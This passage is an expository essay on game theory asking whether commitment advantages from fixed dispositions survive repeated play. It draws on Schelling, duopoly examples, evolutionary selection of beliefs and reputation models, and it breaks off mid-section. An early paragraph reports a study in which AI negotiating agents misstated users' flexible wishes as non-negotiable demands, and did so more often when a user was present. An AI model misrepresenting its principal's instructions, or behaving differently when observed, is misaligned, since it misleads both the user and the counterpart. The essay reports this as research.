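# Whether commitment advantages survive adaptive counterparts and repeated interaction

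## How a fixed disposition can beat a flexible one in a single encounter

In game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, a player can gain from being unable to adjust. If the others expect it not to change its behavior, their best response is often to yield, and the extra payoff it collects is its commitment advantage. A player may be bound by a contract, an order, or a disposition, which is a lasting trait, such as stubbornness or overconfidence, that shapes how it acts from one encounter to the next. Economists have discussed the effect since the 1950s, and the standard demonstrations involve a single meeting between two players. But many real counterparts are adaptive. They learn, test what a player tells them, wait, or take their business elsewhere, and they may meet the same stubborn player many times. Whether the advantage survives such counterparts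 is disputed, and the answer matters wherever more successful dispositions become more common.

Dispositions can spread through populations of AI agents when the successful ones are copied. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated 512 users of AI assistants built on large language models. Each user had told the assistant to act either selfishly or for the group, and users were more likely to copy the set-up of a peer who had earned more. When the assistants played in groups of 64, selfish instructions ended up with at least 81% of the population in all three games, and total payoffs fell to between 4% and 23% of the way from the worst possible result to the best. Groups of four did much better, at 57% to 91%. Selfishness is a different trait from stubbornness, but copying by results would act on either. The copying is more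 direct in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), where altered copies of the most profitable agents replace the bankrupt ones. AI agents can also come close to having a fixed disposition without any copying. According to *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026), they hold an assigned persona through a whole negotiation better than people do, because the other side's behavior affects them less, and they carry nothing over from a hostile meeting into the next one.

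### The power to bind oneself

The usual starting point is the economist Thomas Schelling, who wrote in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". The essay became the second chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Schelling recalled in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that he got the idea in graduate school from reviews of the founding book of game theory.

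His main example is the sale of a house. The house is worth $20,000 to the buyer, and the seller knows it. The buyer could say that he won't pay more than $16,000, but both sides know that he would. If he makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000, his refusal becomes credible. A price of $17,000 would then cost him $22,000, which is more than the house is worth to him. The seller can take $16,000 or keep the house. By making higher prices worse for himself, the buyer has moved the bargain to his end of the range.

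A trait can make a negotiator's position credible, as the bet does. Schelling observes that a shrewd negotiator may find it hard to look as obstinate as a man who truly is obstinate, and that someone who threatens to stab himself on the porch unless he gets $10 is more likely to get the money if his eyes are bloodshot. He also describes how commitments can fail. If the seller doesn't see and understand the buyer's commitment, the buyer has given up his freedom for nothing. The commitment must also be hard to undo, since the seller could find the third party and offer a small sum to cancel the bet. If both sides commit by letter and the letters cross in the post, there is no sale.

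In Schelling's account, bargaining through an agent helps when the agent has instructions that are visibly hard to change. AI agents that negotiate for users sometimes talk as if they had such instructions when they do not. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran 11,200 negotiations across seven games and eight models. Agents presented the user's flexible wishes as fixed demands in 17.35% of runs when a simulated user was present in the conversation, against 2.92% when they had only a written description of those wishes. One agent called a price target non-negotiable although its user had explicitly said it was not a hard minimum. The tactic was barely related to payoff (a median correlation of 0.08). The correlation cannot show why, but Schelling's analysis suggests that an agent that only says it cannot move is still free to move, and the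 other side has no reason to believe otherwise.

### Two firms and one market

A numerical example shows the size of the gain. Two firms sell the same good. Each chooses how many units to make, the price is 12 minus the total number of units, and production costs nothing. A firm that makes *q* units while its rival makes *r* therefore earns *q* × (12 − *q* − *r*).

A best response is the action that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the other player does. Here it is *q* = (12 − *r*)/2, so a firm's best response falls by half a unit for each extra unit its rival makes. If both firms adjust this way, they settle at 4 units each. This is the only Nash equilibrium, a point where each output is a best response to the other. The price is 4 and each firm earns 16.

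Now suppose one firm fixes its output at 6 and the other sees this before choosing its own. The flexible firm's best response is (12 − 6)/2 = 3. The price falls to 3, so the fixed firm earns 18 and the flexible firm earns 9. Six is also the best output to fix. If a firm commits to *q*, its rival makes (12 − *q*)/2, the price is also (12 − *q*)/2, and the committed firm's profit of *q*(12 − *q*)/2 is largest at *q* = 6. This maximum of 18 is the firm's Stackelberg payoff, the most a player can get by fixing its action first and having the other best-respond.

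A commitment, in the strict sense used here, is a choice that a player cannot take back. Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, stresses that the leader must be unable to backtrack and that the follower must see the choice before moving. An announcement alone is not enough for the two firms, because once the rival has settled on 3 units, the firm that promised to make 6 would do better with 4.5, which would bring in 20.25. A rival who can work this out will not cut its output to 3 because of a promise alone.

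A player can even benefit from committing to an action that looks foolish. In a small game that Conitzer uses, one player chooses between Up and Down, and Up gives her exactly one point more than Down whatever the other player does. Without commitment, the other player expects Up and answers with Left, and both get 1. If she commits to Down, his best response becomes Right, and she gets 2 while he still gets 1. She gains because his switch to Right adds two points to her payoff, while playing Down takes away only one.

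In the market, the leader gains at the rival's expense, and only if the rival doesn't commit too. If both firms commit to selling 6 units, the total of 12 drives the price to zero and neither earns anything. The same problem arises with Schelling's pair of crossed letters.

### Overconfidence in place of a contract

The committed firm need not have planned its commitment. Suppose one firm believes that the price is 15 minus total output when it is actually 12 minus total output, and its rival knows both the true figure and the firm's mistaken belief. Given that belief, the overconfident firm's best response is (15 − *r*)/2, while the accurate firm's is still (12 − *q*)/2. Both rules hold only when the overconfident firm produces 6 and the accurate firm produces 3, so profits are again 18 and 9.

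The firm's mistaken belief therefore leads it to the same outcome as the best possible commitment, though the firm does not know this. It expected a price of 6 and a profit of 36, but gets a price of 3 and a profit of 18. That profit is still higher than the 16 it would have earned with a correct view of the market.

Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2005), in *The Dynamic Evolution of Preferences*, explain the gain by splitting the effect of a disposition in two. The disposition changes what its holder does, which lowers the holder's payoff because the holder no longer picks the best action. It also changes what the opponent does. A small bias causes a negligible loss through the first effect but still changes the opponent's behavior appreciably. For example, a firm that overestimates the intercept by 0.3 makes 4.2 units where an accurate firm would make 4. If its rival stayed at 4, the error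 would reduce its profit by 0.04. But the rival sees the bias and drops to 3.9, which adds 0.42, so the firm earns 16.38 instead of 16.

Against an accurate rival, an overconfident firm earns the most when it overestimates by 3. If it overestimates by 6, it produces 8 units and earns 16, the same as it would have earned with an accurate estimate. With any larger overestimate, it earns less than that.

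Overconfidence is also a weaker commitment than a fixed output. An overconfident firm still cuts its output by half a unit for each unit its rival adds, but it starts from too high a figure. If two such firms see each other's beliefs, they each produce 5 units, the price is 2, and each earns 10. That profit is low, but much better than the zero that two firms with fixed outputs earn.

| Firm A | Firm B | Outputs | Price | Profits |
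|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible and accurate | Flexible and accurate | 4 and 4 | 4 | 16 and 16 |
| Fixed at 6 | Flexible and accurate | 6 and 3 | 3 | 18 and 9 |
| Fixed at 6 | Fixed at 6 | 6 and 6 | 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Overconfident | Flexible and accurate | 6 and 3 | 3 | 18 and 9 |
| Overconfident | Overconfident | 5 and 5 | 2 | 10 and 10 |

Heifetz and colleagues analyze a family of games in which each player's action affects the other's return by some factor *b*, which they keep strictly between −1 and 1. The market is the limiting case *b* = 1, in which two firms sell an identical good, and the formulas for outputs and profits still apply.

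### Which belief spreads

A firm that could choose its beliefs by their results would choose overconfidence, whether its rival was accurate or overconfident. Against an accurate rival, it earns 18 if overconfident and 16 if accurate. Against an overconfident rival, it earns 10 if overconfident and 9 if accurate. But two overconfident firms earn 10 each, while two accurate firms would earn 16 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, but both would do better if neither did.

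Firms do not usually choose their beliefs, but selection can determine which beliefs become common. Selection depends on fitness, the real payoff that determines which types multiply, regardless of what anyone believes or wants. The overconfident firm expects to earn 36, but its fitness is 18. Huck and Oechssler (1998), in *The Indirect Evolutionary Approach To Explaining Fair Allocations*, make the same distinction between the subjective utility that guides a player's decisions and the material payoff that affects how common the player's type becomes.

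*Evolutionarily stable preferences* (Alger, 2022) calls a type evolutionarily stable if a small group of newcomers of another type cannot displace it. In the two-firm example, firms meet in random pairs, and a small share *ε* of an accurate population turns overconfident. The accurate firms earn 16(1 − *ε*) + 9*ε* on average, while the newcomers earn 18(1 − *ε*) + 10*ε*, which is more, so accuracy is not stable. In an overconfident population, a few accurate newcomers earn 9(1 − *ε*) + 16*ε* while the residents earn 10(1 − *ε*) + 18*ε*, so the newcomers disappear. Visible overconfidence therefore spreads from any starting share, and average profit falls from 16 when all firms are accurate to 10 when all are overconfident.

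By contrast, firms fixed at 6 can invade a flexible population but never take it over. A fixed firm earns more than a flexible one when fixed firms are rare, but it earns nothing against another fixed firm, whereas a flexible firm still earns 9 against a fixed one. The two types do equally well when 2 firms in 11 are fixed, each earning about 14.7 on average.

Such models take the indirect evolutionary approach. In the older, direct approach, evolution acts on the strategies that players come with. In the indirect approach, it acts on their preferences or beliefs. Players act sensibly given what they want or believe, and the real payoffs from their actions determine which preferences or beliefs become more common. Alger traces the literature to the economist Robert Frank and to Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari, whose 1992 paper formalized the approach. In *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His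 Own Utility Function* (1987), Frank argued that being known to blush can be a great advantage where a deal rests on trust. A blush that gives away a lie is embarrassing at the time, but people can do business with someone who cannot lie well. The tastes that emerge in his model commit people to actions that will later look unattractive.

Vengefulness can work the same way. In a game that Huck and Oechssler use, a proposer offers to divide a sum of 2 either evenly or with almost all of it for himself, and a responder accepts or leaves both with nothing. A responder who cares only about money accepts even the small share. One who enjoys rejecting insulting offers would lose that share, but a proposer who recognizes this disposition offers an even split, and the responder gets 1.

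The details of the trait seem to matter less than its effect on the opponent. Alger considers two players who draw on a common resource, such as a lake with fish. A spiteful player, who dislikes the other's success, enters a population of players who care only about their own. The spiteful player fishes more, its opponent responds by fishing less, and the entrant's fitness is about 16.02, compared with 16 for the residents. This tiny advantage is enough for spite to spread while it is rare. Other models show the same effect in other settings, including Kyle and Wang's 1997 model of overconfident traders in financial markets.

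### What the example takes for granted

The gain from 16 to 18 depends on five assumptions. Changing them one at a time shows how much each of them carries.

- The rival sees the disposition. If it does not, and makes its usual 4 units, the firm fixed at 6 sells at a price of 2 and earns 12, well below the 16 it would have had by adjusting. An overconfident firm that also expects 4 from its rival makes 5.5 and earns 13.75. Huck and Oechssler note that Güth and Yaari assumed players could recognize one another's preferences, and they doubt that this usually holds, since every responder has reason to pass for a vengeful one. In Alger's survey, players who look only to their own fitness prevail again once preferences are hidden.
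- The rival best-responds. A rival that stayed at 4 units out of anger or principle would earn 8 where it could have had 9. The fixed firm would earn 12 where it expected 18. Resistance thus costs the rival 1 and the stubborn firm 6.
- The rival responds once. In a single encounter nobody has a reason to pay that 1. In a repeated game, where the same players meet round after round and can act on what happened before, a rival might pay it now in the hope of a better deal later. How attractive this is depends on the rival's discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the worth today of a payoff of 1 in the next round. At 0.9, a profit of 9 in every round is worth 90 in total; at 0.5 it is worth 18. Players with a factor near 1 are patient.
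- The rival cannot leave. Its outside option, meaning what it would get by walking away, is nothing, so it accepts 9. The market is a misleading guide on this point, because a competitor's exit is good news for the firm that stays: alone, it would sell 6 units at a price of 6 and earn 36. In bargaining or joint work the stubborn party needs the other. Schelling's seller, given a second buyer at $17,000, would let the man with the $16,000 bet keep his bet.
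- The disposition ignores results. The overconfident firm expected a price of 6 and sees a price of 3. After one encounter it has had no time to draw the obvious conclusion, and if it ever did, its advantage would go with its error. Heifetz and colleagues turn this around and suggest that selection may favor people who cling to a flattering belief against the evidence, since those who correct it lose the strategic benefit.

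There are three competing answers to what happens when opponents adapt and encounters repeat. The first is that the advantage lasts, and may grow, because a player who never yields builds a reputation for it and later opponents give way sooner. The second is that the advantage erodes as patient opponents hold out, partners go elsewhere, and overconfident players learn from their losses. The third is that the outcome depends on conditions that can be stated in advance: how well others can see the disposition, how they learn, what they could earn by leaving, and whether the disposition changes in response to evidence.

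## The case that repeated play strengthens commitment

In a single encounter, a hidden disposition is a handicap, as it was for the firm fixed at 6 units. Repetition can overcome this because a rival who cannot see a firm's disposition can still see its record. A firm that has made 6 units every year for a decade will probably make 6 next year, whatever its reasons. But a flexible firm that cares about later profits can deliberately build the same record as a stubborn one, so the commitment advantage may be open to players with no fixed disposition, as long as others think they might have one.

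In economics, a commitment type is a player who follows one fixed strategy whatever happens. A player's reputation is the probability that others assign to its being such a type, based on its record. In the models below, this probability usually starts very small.

### The chain store

The theory grew out of a puzzle that the economist Reinhard Selten published in 1978. A chain store has branches in many towns. In each town in turn, a local competitor decides whether to open a shop, and if it does, the chain either shares the market or starts a price war that hurts both. A price war never pays in the town where it takes place, so the only reason to fight is to deter competitors in later towns. In the last town there is nobody left to deter, so the chain will share, and the competitor, knowing this, will enter. A price war in the second-to-last town therefore can't deter anyone, so the chain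 will share there too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, so every competitor enters and the chain never fights.

The problem with Selten's argument is that its prediction stays the same whatever the chain has done before. *Reputation Effects in Repeated Games* (Wolitzky, 2024) gives the example of a chain store that faces entrants in 1,000 towns and has fought each of the first 100. Selten's argument still implies that the next entrant should expect the chain not to fight, even though that prediction has been wrong 100 times in a row.

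Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, removed the puzzle by making competitors slightly unsure what kind of chain they face. In their model there is a small chance that the chain is tough, meaning that it likes fighting and always fights. A competitor gets 0 if it stays out, *b* if it enters and the chain shares, and *b* − 1 if it enters and the chain fights, with *b* between 0 and 1. An ordinary chain gets more than 1 from a town that nobody enters, 0 from sharing and −1 from fighting. If it shares even once, it reveals that it is ordinary, and every later competitor enters.

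In equilibrium, a competitor with *n* towns left to play, including its own, stays out if the chain's reputation for toughness is above *b* to the power *n*. Kreps and Wilson take the case where *b* is 1/2 and the chain starts with a reputation of 1/10. The reputation needed to keep a competitor out is 1/2 in the last town, 1/4 in the one before, then 1/8, then 1/16. Since 1/10 lies between 1/8 and 1/16, competitors stay out until only three towns remain. With 1,000 towns, the chain keeps 997 of them without a fight. If its initial reputation were 1/1,000, only the last nine towns would be open to challenge.

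Deterrence is less reliable near the end of the game. When the third-last competitor enters, an ordinary chain fights with probability 1/3, so the competitor faces a fight with probability 0.4 (0.1 from a tough chain and 0.3 from an ordinary one). Entering is worth 0.1 on average, slightly more than staying out. If the chain does fight, its reputation rises to 0.25 (0.1/0.4), and the next competitor is no longer sure that it wants to enter. An ordinary chain always shares the last town.

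Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, independently reached a similar result. They showed that a price war can be profitable overall, although it loses money in the market where it happens, because it can keep entrants out of other markets if they suspect that the firm follows a simple rule such as always fighting. Many economists at the time thought that cutting prices to ruin a rival was irrational, because the losses were certain and new rivals would appear as soon as prices rose again. Milgrom and Roberts also found that the firm will spend more on its reputation the more often it expects to use it, so a longer horizon and a higher discount factor both strengthen the effect.

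Their model is hard to test because a successful reputation leaves few price wars to observe. As the entrants' doubt shrinks toward zero, the chance that a price war occurs also goes to zero, but the power of a price war to deter entry does not. Milgrom and Roberts cite government studies from the early twentieth century that found shipping lines using "fighting ships" to undercut newcomers, but they concede that it is hard to tell whether the lines did this to deter later entrants.

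A more serious objection is that the result depends on the type of player the modeler adds. A small chance that the chain always shares would change nothing. In the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma, a small chance that each player copies the other's last move leads both to cooperate until shortly before the end. Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin showed in 1986 that adding the right type can support almost any payoffs that give each player more than the one-shot equilibrium. A skeptic could say that the chain-store modelers assumed their result when they chose which type to add.

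### How often opponents can doubt

Levine and Fudenberg (1989) replied in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*. They looked for a lower bound on one player's payoff rather than working out what everyone does in equilibrium. Their model has one long-run player, who cares about all future rounds, and a series of short-run players, who each care only about the round they play but know what happened in earlier rounds.

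The two-firm market can illustrate the argument if each firm has only two options. Each year, a long-lived firm makes 4 or 6 units and faces a new rival that makes 3 or 4. The price is still 12 minus total output.

| Firm makes | Rival makes | Firm earns | Rival earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| 4 | 3 | 20 | 15 |
| 6 | 4 | 12 | 8 |
| 6 | 3 | 18 | 9 |

In a single year, the firm earns more by making 4 units than 6, whatever the rival does, so the rival also makes 4 and both earn 16. The firm's Stackelberg payoff is again 18. The rival prefers to make 3 units when it thinks the probability that the firm will make 6 is above a threshold of 0.5.

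Now suppose that each rival begins with a belief of 0.01 that the firm is a commitment type that always makes 6, and updates this belief on the record. Suppose also that the firm does make 6 every year, for whatever reason. By Bayes' rule, its reputation after a year of 6 units is

new reputation = old reputation ÷ probability that the rival gave to 6 units.

If the rival was certain of 6 units, the reputation doesn't change. If the rival gave it a probability of 0.25, the reputation quadruples. Whenever the rival doubts the firm enough to make 4 units, it has given 6 units a probability of at most 0.5, so the firm's reputation at least doubles. But a reputation is a probability and can't exceed 1, so one that starts at 0.01 can double only six times, to 0.64. Rivals can therefore doubt the firm enough to make 4 units in at most six years, however long the firm stays in business.

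In general, if the starting reputation is *μ* and the threshold belief is *q*, there can be at most ln *μ* / ln *q* doubtful rounds. Here that is ln 0.01 / ln 0.5, or about 6.6, so at most six. Because the limit is logarithmic, it grows slowly as the starting reputation shrinks. A reputation of 0.0001, a hundred times smaller, raises the limit by only seven rounds.

The bound on payoffs follows directly. In the worst case all the doubtful rounds, say *K* of them, come first, when payoffs weigh most. With a discount factor of *δ*, and payoffs expressed as an average per round, the firm earns at least

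(1 − *δ*^*K*) × 12 + *δ*^*K* × 18.

This payoff approaches 18 as *δ* approaches 1. A flexible firm could make 6 units every year, so it must earn at least this much in any Nash equilibrium.

| Starting reputation | Doubtful rounds at most | Floor at *δ* = 0.9 | Floor at *δ* = 0.99 | Floor at *δ* = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 6 | 15.19 | 17.65 | 17.96 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 13 | 13.53 | 17.27 | 17.92 |
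| 1 in 1,000,000 | 19 | 12.81 | 16.96 | 17.89 |

These floors depend heavily on the firm's patience. At a discount factor of 0.9, every floor in the table is below the 16 the firm would earn without any reputation, so the bound does not show that reputation helps. With a starting reputation of 1 in 100, the floor rises above 16 only when the discount factor exceeds about 0.935.

This answers the objection to the chain-store models. The count doesn't change if rivals also suspect the firm of being many other types, such as one that makes 6 units in even years only, as long as they give some positive probability to the type that always makes 6. The result is also unusually precise for a repeated game. Patience normally widens the range of equilibrium outcomes, but here it narrows the range by raising the bottom.

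As Wolitzky points out, rivals only need to expect 6 units, not to believe that the firm is stubborn. If everyone thinks a flexible firm would make 6 units anyway, rivals learn nothing from another year of 6 units, so the firm's reputation stays at 0.01 forever, but every rival still makes 3.

Levine and Fudenberg caution that when players move in turn, different strategies can look the same. For instance, as long as nobody enters a market, a chain that would fight entry and a chain that would share the market have identical records. Play must also last longer than the doubt for the argument to hold, and *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024) observes that an early exit can prevent this. Patient opponents are a harder case than these short-run rivals.

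### Records that are noisy or incomplete

Records of past behavior are seldom as clear as an annual output figure. In 1992 Fudenberg and Levine extended their result to opponents who see only a noisy signal of what the long-run player did. Mailath's *Reputation Effects* (2007) illustrates the extension with a restaurant that chooses high or low effort. Each customer chooses an expensive or a cheap meal without seeing the effort. The restaurant earns 2 from high effort and an expensive meal, 3 from low effort and an expensive meal, and 1 from low effort and a cheap meal. Customers want the expensive meal only if effort is high. In a single round, the restaurant chooses low effort and customers order the cheap meal, so it earns 1. It would prefer to commit to high effort and earn 2.

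Suppose high effort leads to a good meal 80% of the time and low effort 40% of the time, and customers learn only whether earlier meals were good. A restaurant that always works hard will sometimes serve a bad meal and lose some of its reputation. But its reputation rises on average, because good meals turn up more often than customers expected from a restaurant that might be shirking. Fudenberg and Levine proved that, with a probability as close to 1 as one likes, customers' predictions are far off in only a limited number of rounds. That number depends on the noise and the starting reputation, but not on the restaurant's patience. A sufficiently patient restaurant therefore again earns at least close to 2.

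Noise even makes reputation more valuable. Without any possible commitment type, customers can keep the restaurant honest only by switching to the cheap meal after some bad ones, and they will often do so when the restaurant had worked hard and was merely unlucky. Mailath gives the best average payoff it can then hope for as 2 − (1 − *p*)/(*p* − *q*), where *p* and *q* are the chances of a good meal after high and low effort. With 80% and 40% this is 1.5. A small chance that the restaurant is committed to high effort lifts the floor for a patient restaurant to nearly 2, above the best it could otherwise reach. (Whether such a reputation lasts once customers keep misreading bad luck is another matter.)

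The player can sometimes do even better by committing to be less than perfectly reliable. A restaurant known to work hard slightly more than half the time would still sell the expensive meal and earn about 2.5. Customers can learn how often the restaurant works hard from a long record, just as they can learn that a coin is biased.

The record has a different gap when opponents see what a player did but not what it was responding to. A country that wants to deter attacks needs a reputation for fighting back when attacked and keeping the peace otherwise. Potential attackers may know how often it has fought, but not whether it had detected an attack each time. If it has fought in one year out of ten, they could conclude that it retaliates, or that it fights at random, in which case not attacking would make them no safer. Luo and Wolitzky (2024) asked in *Marginal Reputation* when the commitment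 advantage survives this ambiguity.

In their example, a defender that detects no attack gets 1 if it doesn't fight and *x* if it does. A defender that detects an attack gets *y* if it doesn't fight and 0 if it does. Fighting therefore lowers its payoff by 1 − *x* when it detects no attack and by *y* when it detects one. If the loss from retaliating is smaller than the loss from fighting unprovoked (*x* + *y* < 1), a patient defender is guaranteed at least its Stackelberg payoff. If the loss from retaliating is larger, the commitment advantage disappears when the defender is initially unlikely to be committed.

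Suppose that detection is right 90% of the time and *y* is 0.3. If *x* is also 0.3, an unprovoked fight lowers the defender's payoff by 0.7, and a patient defender can count on getting 0.9. If *x* is 0.9, an unprovoked fight lowers the payoff by 0.1, and the defender gets about 0.37, the same as if it never fought and everyone attacked it. The results differ because a flexible defender that needs to fight now and then to look tough will do so when fighting lowers its payoff least. If that is when it has been attacked, a record of fighting is good evidence of retaliation. If unprovoked fights lower its payoff less, attackers infer that a flexible defender is choosing those, and its record doesn't deter them.

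Luo and Wolitzky generalize this into a test. The strategy a player wants to be known for must give the player a higher payoff than any other strategy that would produce the same frequencies of actions. They also apply it to advisers whose past recommendations are public but whose information is private. Repetition can therefore make up for a hidden disposition even when part of the record is missing, but only if the strategy passes this test.

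### Bargaining when one side may be obstinate

Bargaining poses a harder problem because both sides may be patient and may want to look stubborn. A commitment type in bargaining, also called an obstinate type, always demands the same share and accepts nothing less.

In the simpler case, two players take turns proposing how to divide a sum, and only one of them may be obstinate. That player has a small chance of being a type that insists on, say, 60%, while the other is known to be flexible. Abreu and Gul (2000), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, credit the analysis of this case to Roger Myerson's 1991 textbook on game theory. Myerson showed that as the time between offers shrinks to zero, so that both players lose little by waiting for one more offer, they agree without delay on 60% for the player who may be obstinate. This holds however small the chance of obstinacy is, and regardless of which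 player is more patient.

The player known to be flexible gains nothing by waiting to find out whether the other is bluffing. A bluffer will get 60% of the sum almost at once by keeping up the act, so it has no reason to admit the bluff for less, and waiting only delays the agreement. If neither player were suspected of being obstinate, two equally patient players who make offers at equal intervals would split the sum about evenly, so the suspicion alone is worth a tenth of the sum to the suspected player.

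### Bargaining when both sides may be obstinate

Abreu and Gul's contribution was to make each player uncertain whether the other is obstinate. Each begins by stating a demand, and a flexible player chooses one that some obstinate type would make. If the demands add up to more than the whole, someone has to give way. A player who makes any new offer reveals that it is flexible and then, like the player known to be flexible in Myerson's model, gives in immediately. In *Bargaining and Reputation*, lecture notes with the same title as Abreu and Gul's paper, Levin (2006) writes that to reveal flexibility is basically to admit defeat. In effect, each player can only hold out or accept the other's demand.

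Such a contest is a war of attrition, in which both players lose something by waiting and the first to quit concedes the prize to the other. Kreps and Wilson had already found one in a two-sided version of the chain-store game, which they compared to a game of chicken.

Consider two players who each demand 0.6 of a sum of 1 and discount the future at the same rate *r*. A player who gives in gets 0.4, so it loses *r* × 0.4 per unit of time by waiting. If the opponent gives in first, the player gets 0.6, a gain of 0.2. The player is therefore indifferent between waiting and giving in when the opponent gives in at a rate *λ* such that *λ* × 0.2 = *r* × 0.4, which makes *λ* = 2*r*. If the opponent gave in faster than this, the player would wait, and if it gave in more slowly, the player would quit at once. The contest can last only if both give in at the rate 2*r*. With a discount rate of 1%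 a day, each player who is still holding out has a 2% chance of giving in on any given day.

For demands *α*₁ and *α*₂, player 1 gives in at the rate

*λ*₁ = *r*₂(1 − *α*₁) / (*α*₁ + *α*₂ − 1),

and player 2's rate has the same form with the numbers exchanged. Player 1's rate depends on player 2's impatience, because it has to be just high enough to keep player 2 waiting.

Only flexible players give in, so a player's reputation grows as long as it holds out. Growing at 2% a day, a reputation of 0.10 takes about 115 days to reach certainty, and a reputation of 0.01 takes about 230. But both players must reach certainty on the same day. If player A became certainly obstinate on day 115 while player B might still be flexible, a flexible B would give in that day. A flexible A, foreseeing this, would stop giving in shortly before day 115, and the calculation above would no longer hold.

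The player with the weaker reputation must therefore give in at the start often enough to bring its reputation up to the other's. Suppose A has a reputation of 0.10 and B a reputation of 0.01. Out of 100 players in B's position, one is obstinate and 99 are flexible. If 90 of the flexible ones give in immediately, ten remain, one of them obstinate, so a B that holds out now has a reputation of 0.10, equal to A's. B therefore gives in immediately with probability 0.9. A flexible A gets 0.6 if B gives in and expects 0.4 if B holds out, for an overall expected payoff of 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58. A flexible B expects 0.40, the same as it would get by accepting A's demand immediately.

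With equal reputations, neither player gives in at the start. Each then expects only 0.40, for a total of 0.80, so delay destroys a fifth of the amount they are dividing. They nearly always agree in the end; if both have a reputation of 0.01, the chance that they never do is 1 in 10,000.

Patience can substitute for reputation. The table shows what flexible players expect when both demand 0.6.

| A's reputation | B's reputation | Discount rates | Chance that B gives in at once | A expects | B expects |
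|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | Equal | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.10 | 0.01 | Equal | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | B's twice A's | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | B's ten times A's | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

Being twice as patient as the opponent helps a player as much here as having ten times the opponent's reputation. Abreu and Gul prove more generally that as one player becomes far more patient than the other, it gets the largest demand available to it from any flexible opponent.

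They also show that demanding more weakens a player. Suppose A demands 0.6 of the sum and B demands 0.5, they are equally patient, and each has a 0.01 reputation for obstinacy. A then gives in immediately with probability 0.60, and B expects 0.46, compared with 0.40 if it had matched A's demand. The effect grows as obstinacy becomes rarer, and at reputations of one in a million A gives in immediately with probability 0.94. When players can choose among many demands and obstinate types are very rare, flexible players therefore make nearly compatible demands. Delay disappears, and they divide the sum in inverse proportion to their discount rates, so a player twice as patient as its opponent gets two thirds.

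Abreu and Gul's result qualifies the claim that repetition strengthens commitment. If only one side can be stubborn, it gains as much from the slightest suspicion that it is stubborn as it would from a known commitment. If both can be, the side with more patience or a stronger reputation for stubbornness gains, and evenly matched players either settle near the middle or waste part of the sum. Unlike earlier theories of bargaining, the result does not depend on who makes offers when, as long as both sides can make them often.

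Repeated play rewards players for seeming committed, but those who really are committed do slightly worse than flexible players who imitate them. A flexible player can copy an obstinate one for as long as that helps and then stop, so it never does worse. In the contest with equal reputations of 0.10, a flexible player expects 0.400 and an obstinate one 0.387, because the obstinate player holds out even against an opponent who will never yield. Abreu and Gul take the share of obstinate players as given; Abreu and Rajiv Sethi later asked whether selection would maintain it.

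### A laboratory test

Embrey, Frechette and Lehrer (2015), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, tested Abreu and Gul's model in the laboratory. They introduced obstinate types with fixed demands and observed how the human subjects bargained. Subjects who were free to ask for anything copied the obstinate types' demands, which is the model's central prediction. Embrey and colleagues also found signs of a complementary type, whose opening demands accommodated those of the obstinate players. The quantitative fit was weaker, because subjects made aggressive demands more often and stayed in conflicts longer than the theory predicts.

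The mimicry is good evidence that people need not be stubborn themselves to see the value of a stubborn reputation. It is weaker evidence about bargaining outside the laboratory, because the experimenters supplied the obstinate types. In the theory, the size of the advantage depends on each side's estimate of the chance that the other will never yield, and bargainers outside the laboratory have to guess that chance. The long conflicts are also a reason for caution, since each extra day of holding out uses up some of the gain that the reputation was meant to secure.

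## The case that patient or sceptical opponents undo it

In the two-firm market, a patient firm that always makes 6 units can count on a profit of nearly 18 a year. That guarantee depends on rivals who each stay for one year and read the firm's record correctly. A rival who will return next year has an additional reason to resist. Customers who are mistaken about how a committed firm behaves may never recognize one.

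### What resistance costs and what it can win

Against a firm that makes 6 units, a rival who holds out at 4 units earns 8 a year instead of the 9 it would get by yielding. If the firm gives in and goes back to 4 units, the rival earns 16, a gain of 7 a year over yielding. A rival who stays only one year never collects this gain. But at a discount factor of 0.9, a gain of 7 every year is worth 70 today, so a long-run rival would risk 1 for only a 1 in 71 chance that the firm gives in. At 0.99, a 1 in 701 chance is enough.

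The firm has less to gain from the fight than the rival. While the rival holds out, the firm earns 12 a year instead of the 16 it would get by giving in. It gives up 4 a year for the chance to gain 2 a year, since it would earn 18 if the rival yielded. At a discount factor of 0.9, fighting is worthwhile only if the chance that the rival yields is at least 1 in 6. If each side knew the other was flexible, the rival would be much better placed to wait. The rival's suspicion that the firm will never give in protects the firm, and the question is how well it does so against an opponent who thinks ahead.

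### An opponent who has no doubts and still does not yield

Levine and Fudenberg argue that opponents can doubt what the player will do next in only a limited number of rounds. A short-run opponent without such doubts plays its best response, but a patient one may not. Schmidt (1993) showed this with a counterexample in *Reputation and Equilibrium Characterization in Repeated Games with Conflicting Interests*. Pei (2021) presents the counterexample as follows in *Lecture 6*, a set of slides on reputation, with player 1's payoff first in each cell.

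| | Left | Center | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 10, 10 | 0, 0 | −7, 9 |
| Bottom | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |

Player 1 would like to be known for always playing Top, since player 2's best response is Left and both then get 10. Player 2 thinks there is an 80% chance that player 1 is flexible, a 10% chance that it always plays Top, and a 10% chance that it is a punishing type. The punishing type plays Top as long as player 2 alternates between Left and Right, and plays Bottom forever once player 2 deviates.

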